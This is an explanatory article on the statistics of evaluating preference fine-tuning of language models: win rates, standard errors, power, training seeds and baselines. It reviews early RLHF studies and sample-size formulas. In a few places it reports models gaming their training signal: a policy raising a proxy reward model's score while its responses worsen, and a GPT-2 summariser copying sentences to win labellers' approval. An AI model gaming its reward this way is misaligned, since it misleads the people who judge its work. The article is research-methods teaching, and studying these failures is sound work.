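# Sample sizes and baselines for evaluating preference fine-tuning

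## What does the claim that preference fine-tuning works assert?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. Developers use preference fine-tuning because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tone or the right amount of detail, are hard to define in writing, but people can compare two answers fairly easily. The introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other two are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, and the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks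 the model's answers to problems such as those in mathematics.

The claim that preference fine-tuning "worked" can mean at least five things, each requiring different evidence. Some require only more test prompts, but because chance enters the fine-tuning procedure at several steps, others require repeating the whole training run, which takes far more compute.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

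The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. Developers usually train the resulting SFT model further and keep a frozen copy as the reference model, from which they measure drift.

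Next, annotators compare responses. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the responses, including the chosen one, may be wrong. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

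A reward model then turns the comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

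Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score for a prompt changes none of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of reward. If one policy averages 4.2 under one reward model and another policy averages 3.1 under a different one, a reader therefore cannot tell from those averages which policy is better.

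In the last step the language model being trained, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

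The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on responses typical of the SFT model and becomes less trustworthy far from them. Its score is a proxy for quality, and a policy can raise that score while its responses get worse (overoptimisation). A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence that training worked.

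Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the problem above. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

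The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels once the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the comparisons themselves, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

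Minimising the DPO loss widens the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. DPO has fewer sources of randomness than PPO because it fits no separate reward model and samples no responses during training. The result still depends on which comparisons the annotators happened to supply.

### Win rate and margin

The usual measure of success is the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers a response from policy $\pi$ to one from a named opponent $\pi'$ on the same prompt:

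$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

An evaluator estimates the win rate by sampling a response from each model for every test prompt, asking a person or another language model which is better, and counting how often the fine-tuned model wins. The margin is the win rate minus 50%, so a win rate of 58% is a margin of 8 percentage points.

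*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that win rate is the only evaluation that rests on preference data alone. Other measures leave out either what judges prefer or how often the model produces the responses being compared. Average reward gives the same information only where the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. This result is a good reason to report win rates, but it doesn't show that preference is the right target for every claim.

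A win rate also means little unless the baseline is stated. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Against the SFT model, it was about 73%.

### Five claims

A report that preference fine-tuning works may assert any of the following:

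1. This checkpoint (one saved set of weights) beats the model it started from.
2. This recipe reliably improves a model.
3. Method A beats method B, for instance DPO beats PPO.
4. The gain holds across model sizes and model families.
5. The training instilled a property, such as honesty, that holds outside the tested prompts.

The checkpoint claim is the easiest to support. A deployed model comes from a single training run, and the people who use it never interact with the models that other runs would have produced, so further runs add no evidence for this claim. Supporting it requires many prompts of the kind users will send, and enough responses and judgments to average out their noise.

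The recipe claim can't be tested without repeated training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. Write $L(s)$ for the expected score of the run with random seed $s$, the number that fixes the run's random choices. The checkpoint claim is about $L(s)$ for one seed, while the recipe claim is about the average $\theta = \mathbb{E}_S[L(S)]$ over all the seeds one might have used. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT, an older Google language model, 25 times. The original BERT beat all 25 reruns on one standard task and did worse than the reruns on a reading-comprehension test. Small differences in set-up may explain part of this, and the experiment involved pretraining, with no preference data. Still, the original checkpoint alone would have given a misleading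 picture of the procedure on both tasks.

The word "reliably" means more than a good average, because a recipe can improve models on average and still damage one run in five. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which a practitioner trains several models identically, can release only one, and needs to know how representative it is. Whether a quirk of a single run counts as noise depends on the claim. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, notes that researchers who compare models across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. That is appropriate for a claim about a recipe, but it would be a mistake in a safety assessment of a deployed model, because the model's quirks also affect its users.

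A claim about a recipe should also make clear where the recipe begins. New seeds are enough to replicate a recipe that begins with a fixed file of comparisons, but if the recipe includes collecting the comparisons, a true replication needs new annotators and new labels. Outsiders can seldom attempt that because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

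To show that method A beats method B, a study needs several runs of each, preferably in pairs that start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same test prompts, so that effects common to both cancel out when their scores are subtracted. Both methods also need to be tuned with equal care. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, calls it risky to compare methods on score distributions that come from varying the seed alone, and found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 recent computational linguistics papers. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time on five supervised learning tasks. Hyperparameter search, the trial-and-error choice of settings such as the learning rate, changed scores about as much as the random initial weights did, and resampling the data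 changed them more than either. A comparison that varies only the seed therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. These models were not preference-trained, so the proportions may differ for RLHF.

The unit of replication changes again for the claim about sizes and families. Testing one 7-billion-parameter model on ten thousand prompts still gives only one observation of how the gain depends on size. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, all with the GPT-3 architecture, so they had three observations on size and one on family. Even within that family, one gain did not hold at every size. Most of their PPO-trained models were more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but the smallest model trained with their main recipe did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

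The property claim is the hardest to support, because more prompts and more runs don't help if the test measures something else. Ouyang and colleagues wanted honest models but said they did not know how to measure honesty, which would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% against 41%). But it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, even though labellers strongly preferred its outputs. A claim about a property therefore needs several tests of that property, built in different ways and in settings absent from training. Claiming that the *training* instils the property, rather than that one checkpoint has it, also requires repeated training runs.

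### Where the variation comes from

Behind the five claims lie six things that could have turned out differently:

- Prompt: another equally suitable set of test prompts would contain easier or harder cases for the trained model.
- Sampled response: the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, some better than others.
- Judge: people disagree, and the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.
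- Training seed: the order of examples and the responses sampled during reinforcement learning change the final weights.
- Reward model: two reward models fitted to the same comparisons can make different errors, and the policy will exploit whichever errors it meets.
- Draw of preference data: other prompts, response pairs or annotators would have produced a different set of comparisons to learn from.

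Prompts, responses and judges add noise to the evidence for every claim. The seed, reward model and preference data are fixed for a finished checkpoint, so they add uncertainty only to claims that cover more than that checkpoint.

A common shortcut for measuring noise in a model's score is to run the model several times on the same test and report the spread. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the total variance of a score is the variance between prompts plus the average variance between responses to one prompt. Reruns on fixed prompts capture only the second part. A model that answers every question the same way each time would show no spread on a test of 20 questions, even though its score could differ on another 20.

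### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Suppose a judge compares a trained model with its starting model on 100 prompts, one response from each, and prefers the trained model 60 times. The standard error is the typical distance between this measured win rate and the true win rate over all similar prompts. For a win rate $p$ over $n$ prompts with no ties, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100} \approx 0.049$, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.4% to 69.6%. If the study were repeated many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. This interval just excludes 50%, so the result is some evidence of improvement, but the improvement could be trivial or large.

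The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains. This assumption fails when questions come in related groups, and on one reading-comprehension test the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true win rate is 55%, a study with 100 prompts has a power of about 18%, because the interval lies entirely above 50% only if the trained model wins at least 60 times. With 1,000 prompts, the power is about 89%. Studies with low power also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. In this example, every 100-prompt study that detects the improvement reports a win rate of at least 60%, above the true 55%.

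In all of these calculations, $n$ is the number of prompts. The 100 judgments come from one trained model, so the sample size for the claim about the recipe is one, and a single run can't show how much runs differ. Ten thousand prompts would narrow the interval to about one percentage point either side of 60%, but a second run of the same recipe could still score 52%.

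## What evidence did the first RLHF studies give?

RLHF for language models grew out of four papers by OpenAI researchers, the first written jointly with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's choices between short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and better labels to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT in 2022.

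| Study | Models and training runs | Human judgments for training | Baselines | Test and main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Small networks on 15 tasks; one run per task with human labels | 700 comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | Training on the true score; simulated labels | True score, plotted as curves: close to the baseline on robotics, mixed on Atari |
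| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774M parameters; one run per setting | 5,000 four-way choices for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | Original model; SFT; first three sentences; human summaries | 1,024 prompts, three labellers each: 88% over the original model on cheerful style, no interval |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B and 6.7B; one final policy per size | 64,832 comparisons | SFT and pretrained models; human summaries | Unseen Reddit posts: 61% over human summaries, against 43% for an SFT model ten times larger; plots show one standard error |
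| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | GPT-3 with and without examples; SFT; two public instruction datasets | Prompts from unseen customers: 85% over GPT-3, ±3 points (95% interval) |

### Robots and Atari games

Simulated tasks have a true score, so they are a good place to test whether learning from preferences works. Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the learning algorithm, trained a reward model on contractors' choices between clips of one or two seconds, and used the hidden score to measure the result. They also trained a policy directly on the true score, which gave them a demanding baseline. Later researchers had no true score for summaries or essays.

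With 700 comparisons, training on human feedback nearly matched the baseline of training on the true score in all eight robotics tasks. Results varied more across the seven Atari games. Human feedback beat the baseline in Enduro, a driving game, but in Q*bert the policy never learned to finish the first level.

Each of these fifteen results comes from a single run. When a program supplied the comparisons, Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs per robotics task and three per Atari game, but they ran human feedback only once per task. They did so even though they found that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable than training on the true one. Accidents can also affect a single run. One robot's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, so a second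 attempt at Q*bert would have been cheap and would have helped show whether the method or the run was at fault.

The variety of tasks partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. One algorithm, with few changes to its settings, learned something useful on most of fifteen tasks, which is decent evidence for the broad claim that human comparisons can train a competent policy. The paper's claims about methods rest on simulated labels, but they are supported by repeated runs. For instance, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, so rallies went on indefinitely.

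After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do consecutive backflips. An untrained robot doesn't do this by luck, so a single video is enough to show that this checkpoint can do backflips, but not that the training recipe reliably produces the skill.

### The first language models

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing fiction cheerfully, continuing it with vivid description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. For each comparison of two models, they used 1,024 test prompts and had three labellers vote on each. A win rate from 1,024 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, but they left error bars off their graph of win rates because they thought randomness across training runs was the largest source of variance and had no estimate of it.

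Their results for summaries suggest that this caution was right. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 human judgments beat the model trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but beat the model trained on 30,000 in only 40%. On news articles, it beat the 30,000-judgment model in 62% of cases and the 15,000-judgment model in 47%. It's hard to think of a relation between data and quality that would produce this pattern on both datasets. The 40% result is also more than six standard errors below an even split, so an unlucky draw of test prompts can't explain it. The remaining explanations are chance in the reinforcement learning, chance in the labels (which were collected separately for each of these models during training), or some real harm from extra labels. Distinguishing between them would take more than one run per amount of data.

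Ziegler and colleagues' comparison of two ways of collecting labels has the same weakness. They collected labels either throughout training, on the latest policy's responses, or all beforehand, on the original model's responses. On Reddit posts, the first method won 64% of comparisons according to their results table and 71% according to their introduction. On news articles, it also scored three points higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, but they warned that this lead might be largely noise. Repeating runs with human labels was expensive, so it remained unclear whether the first method was better.

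"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used five seeds only in the setting where repeated runs were practical, a 124-million-parameter model with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Runs with the same KL penalty but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. For the two style tasks, the paper therefore adjusted the penalty during training to steer runs towards a chosen distance.

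The style results are good evidence for the checkpoint claim. Labellers preferred the model fine-tuned on 5,000 judgments to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. In summarization, copying the first three sentences of the text beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and by 60% to 40% on news, even though labellers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time and to an SFT model's 97% of the time.

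The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it. Training with ten more seeds would probably have produced more models that copied and won the same labellers' approval. Comparing the model with the three-sentence baseline revealed the problem and took almost no effort.

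### Better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues first dealt with the labelling problem by collecting comparisons in large batches, training the labellers, and continually checking their choices. On one subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4).

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model had a higher win rate, but it also wrote longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, its win rate fell by about five points to roughly 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. The RLHF models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news, which is some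 evidence that what they learned extends beyond Reddit.

The final results describe only two policies. The paper lists six trained with PPO, but no two share the same size, reward model and penalty, so none repeats another. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone took about 320 GPU-days. For the reward models, by contrast, the researchers tried between 3 and 10 seeds and at least seven learning rates, and kept the model that performed best on development data. They rightly excluded the 1,913 posts used for model selection from the final evaluation. But because they kept the best of several runs, someone who trains a single reward model should expect a worse one on average.

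The SFT baseline was trained on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while the RLHF models also benefited from thousands of hours of paid labelling. A fair test of the two methods would have used a similar amount of labour to collect high-quality demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues said was too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that the RLHF models beat much larger SFT models trained on the available data, but not that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than demonstrations.

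### General assistants

InstructGPT extended RLHF from a single task to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers submitted. Ouyang and colleagues split the prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data, and they accepted at most 200 prompts from each. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one group's preferences.

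The baselines were also stronger. To test whether any training on instructions would have helped as much, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. Against their SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8% (each ±2 points), while InstructGPT won 73%. Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

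InstructGPT's win rate was 85% ± 3 points against GPT-3 and 73% ± 2 points against the SFT model. By the usual formula, intervals this narrow correspond to about 540 and 1,900 independent comparisons, respectively. They support the checkpoint claim well, but they don't account for variation between training runs. The comparison with the SFT model also changes both the method and the amount of data, because InstructGPT learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts as well as the SFT model's demonstrations.

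A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described similar work at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They updated the reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, and reported better performance on almost all of their language-processing tests. This schedule makes the recipe claim very hard to check. Each week's policy influences which responses people compare next, so rerunning the last round of training with a new seed would repeat only the end of the process.

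Anthropic's early RLHF work offers a useful comparison for testing claims about a specific property, in this case harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and that for harmlessness they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic then trained one kind of assistant on the helpfulness data alone and another on both sets. The assistant trained on both was significantly more harmless. Because both assistants went through RLHF, the difference points to the harmlessness data rather than to RLHF in general.

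### When few runs were enough

A large effect can make up for a lack of repeats if it is clearly larger than the usual difference between runs. The best hint of that difference in these papers comes from Reddit posts, where the model trained on 30,000 judgments beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60–40, although more data should, if anything, have helped. Win rates against different opponents are hard to compare directly, but the Bradley-Terry model converts a win rate $p$ into a gap between two scores, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and these gaps can be added and subtracted.

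| Comparison | Win rate | Score gap | Win rate if the gap shrank by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 over 60,000 judgments (Ziegler and colleagues) | 60% | 0.4 | 50% |
| Labels gathered during training over labels gathered beforehand, Reddit (Ziegler and colleagues) | 64% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 1.3B RLHF model over larger SFT model (Stiennon and colleagues) | 67%, implied by 61% and 43% against human summaries | 0.7 | 58% |
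| InstructGPT over SFT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 73% | 1.0 | 65% |
| InstructGPT over GPT-3 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 85% | 1.7 | 79% |

This yardstick is crude because it comes from one pair of runs of an older, smaller model, and the two runs also differed in their labels. Still, it separates the cases fairly well. InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 would remain even after several shifts of this size, and the models at all three sizes, each trained separately, beat GPT-3. This is convincing evidence for the modest claim that this kind of training usually makes GPT-3 more useful to people who give it instructions. The lead over the SFT model would probably remain too, though its exact size is much less certain than ±2 points suggests. The advantage of gathering labels during training is too small to trust without repeated training runs. The evidence from Stiennon and colleagues falls between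 these cases in strength, and for several years it rested on one policy at each size.

### The open reproduction

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation experiment from scratch. They used the openly released Pythia language models at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained the SFT model, the reward model and the PPO policy with four random seeds at each size. They then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones on the validation split.

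RLHF again brought significant gains, and larger models again had higher win rates. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and every size, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had searched for good settings separately, so the gain doesn't depend on careful tuning at each step. They also kept failed runs in their analysis, which are among the most useful results a study can publish when it claims that a recipe works reliably. Four seeds are still few for finding rare failures, since a recipe that fails one time in five would get through four runs without a failure about 41% of the time.

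The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, and some of them could make a sound method look broken:

- The end marker: Each training summary ends with a special token that teaches the model to stop. Many programmers use the same token to fill up short examples, and the software then ignores it during SFT. The model never learns to stop and often goes on writing, which adds to RLHF's existing tendency towards longer answers.
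- Dropout: This common technique switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability of a response before and after each update, and with dropout switched on that probability changes even when the weights don't. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason.
- Where to read the reward: The reward model produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end marker counts. In one example it was 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. A program that reads the wrong position therefore trains the policy on the wrong reward.

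Huang and colleagues found what they call a minor typo in the original paper's formula for the reward model's starting weights, and relied on OpenAI's published code instead. A failed attempt to reproduce an RLHF result is therefore weak evidence against the method until someone has ruled out errors in details like this one.

The reproduction tested twelve policies instead of two and added a second family of models. Its results support reasonably well a claim about a recipe for summarising Reddit posts, rather than only about two checkpoints. They also strengthen the claim about size for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement between human labellers in 2020 and GPT-3.5 in 2024 makes it less likely that the gain was a quirk of one group of people, but a model judge also has biases.

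Huang and colleagues, however, trained their reward models on OpenAI's published preference data rather than collecting new human comparisons. The training split contained 92,858 comparisons, more than the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues describe, so the datasets were not identical, but both came from the same labelling project. All twelve policies therefore reflect the tastes and mistakes of the same labellers, and their agreement with one another can't show what policies would learn from a different group of people.

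## How many prompts and judgments does a win rate need?

The number of judgments needed for a reliable win rate depends mainly on how close the two models are. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared models on 1,024 prompts. That was far more than they needed to tell an 88% win rate from an even split, but far too few to detect a 52% win rate. The calculation is simple when people judge finished models on unrelated prompts. It is harder when several judgments share a prompt, and harder still when the judge is a language model.

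### The sample-size formula

Suppose people compare two models on $n$ unrelated prompts, with one judgment per prompt and no ties. If the models are equally good, the measured win rate varies around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which happens by chance in 5% of studies of equal models.

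To detect a real difference in 90% of studies, the true win rate must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold, because an estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below the truth only 10% of the time. Writing $\delta$ for the margin (the win rate minus one half) gives:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

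| True win rate | Margin | Decisive judgments for 90% power | For 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 49 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 87 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 | 785 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,600 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 | 19,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. A study with $n$ judgments can reliably detect a margin of about $1.62/\sqrt{n}$, which is 7 percentage points for 500 judgments and 5 points for Ziegler and colleagues' 1,024.

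The formula requires a guess at the margin. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, and gives the example of a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50, which implies a full study of 731 judgments. But a pilot this small is a poor guide, because the 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. The full study might need only 67 judgments, or the models might be equal and no number would be enough. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest improvement that would matter and plan for that.

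The same caution applies to a study that finds no clear difference. If a trained model wins 51% of 500 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 55%. That result is compatible with a useful improvement and with some harm, and Lee rightly objects to treating such results as evidence that two models are equally good.

### Margins in real comparisons

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Lee examined the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median win rate was 82%, a margin of 0.32 above an even split, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less.

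Lee writes that margins this small imply at least 500 judgments for 90% power, but the paper's formula gives 263 at a margin of exactly 0.10. The 500 comes from the median margin among the six close pairs, 0.072, which requires 506 judgments. It is therefore a typical requirement for the close pairs, and some of them need fewer. Six pairs out of 34 is a small sample. Even if the pairs were independent, the true share of close comparisons could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%.

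Close comparisons are also common outside chat. In BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. But Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, the standard error is about 16 points, so chance alone could move a pair into or out of the close group.

Lee also studied MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated questions, and reports that the variance in preferences between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on the Arena for the same pairs of models. Curated questions plausibly reduce this variance, but the ratio probably overstates the effect. Almost every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so the Arena's variance between prompts (0.102) also includes the randomness of individual votes. On MT-Bench, several people judged the same question, so Lee could separate the variance between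 prompts (0.066) from the variance within them (0.015). Comparing the Arena's 0.102 with the MT-Bench total of 0.081 gives a ratio of about 1.3.

It's also unclear whether curation makes margins larger, as Lee claims. When Lee drew equal numbers of votes from each source, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench. Yet in the paper's summary of margins, MT-Bench has a lower median than the other source (0.285 against 0.321) and a slightly higher share of close pairs (20% against 17.6%). These results are hard to interpret because the two sources cover different sets of models. An evaluator should not assume that curated prompts will make up for a small sample.

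### Choosing which prompts to judge

Lee proves a limit on how much money an evaluator can save by concentrating on the most revealing prompts. Suppose the evaluator sorts prompts into types, such as coding and creative writing, but doesn't know on which types the models differ. In the worst case, no way of dividing the judgments improves much on giving each type judgments in proportion to its share of all prompts, even if the evaluator changes the division as votes arrive. Any other division gives some type less than its share, and the whole difference between the models might lie in that type.

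Concentrating judgments on a few types of prompt can help when the difference between models lies in those types. Lee's two-stage method judges a few prompts of each type, then spends the remaining budget on the types with the largest apparent differences. In a test on existing votes, this gave no benefit on the Arena. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most model pairs did not improve.

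The two-stage method tests whether two models differ on any type of prompt, so it can find a difference even when one model's advantage in coding cancels the other's in writing. To claim that users will prefer a model overall, an evaluator must measure its win rate on the mixture of prompts that users send, or weight the results back to that mixture after over-sampling some types.

### Ties

The formula counts only decisive judgments, so ties increase the total number needed. Among well-sampled Arena pairs, Lee found a median tie rate of 11%, rising to 21% for pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. If a fifth of judgments are ties, collecting 1,050 decisive ones takes about 1,310 in total.

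Some evaluators count a tie as half a win for each model instead of dropping it. With 44 wins, 36 losses and 20 ties, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 55% and splitting them gives 54%. Splitting moves the win rate closer to 50%, but it also reduces the variance because each tie counts as one half. These effects cancel, so both methods need about the same total number of judgments for a given power. A report should still state which method it used so that readers can compare its win rate with another study's.

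### Pairing the comparison

When a judge sees both models' answers to the same prompt, the comparison is already paired: a hard prompt is hard for both models. If the judge instead scores each model separately, the analyst should subtract one score from the other on each prompt before computing a standard error. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}.$$

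The last term is the benefit of pairing. The more the models overlap in which prompts are easy for them, the smaller the standard error, even without more prompts or judgments.

Researchers often compare two training methods by measuring each against a shared opponent. If they want to know which method is better, they should compare the two directly, because that takes fewer judgments. Suppose method A beats the opponent 55% of the time and method B beats it 50% of the time. If the two sets of verdicts are uncorrelated, detecting the difference with 90% power takes about 2,100 prompts and 4,200 judgments. A correlation of 0.5 halves both numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A would also beat B in 55% of direct comparisons, and detecting that with the same power takes only 1,050 judgments.

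### Several answers to the same prompt

Models give varying answers, so an evaluator can also reduce noise by sampling each model several times per prompt. To detect an average score difference of $\Delta$, Miller calculates the number of prompts as

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between prompts in the true difference between the models. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the noise in each model's sampled answers, $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt, and the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% test with 80% power. Extra answers reduce only the sampling noise. In an example with 198 questions, $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 1/6$, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Sampling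 more than ten answers reduces it only slightly further.

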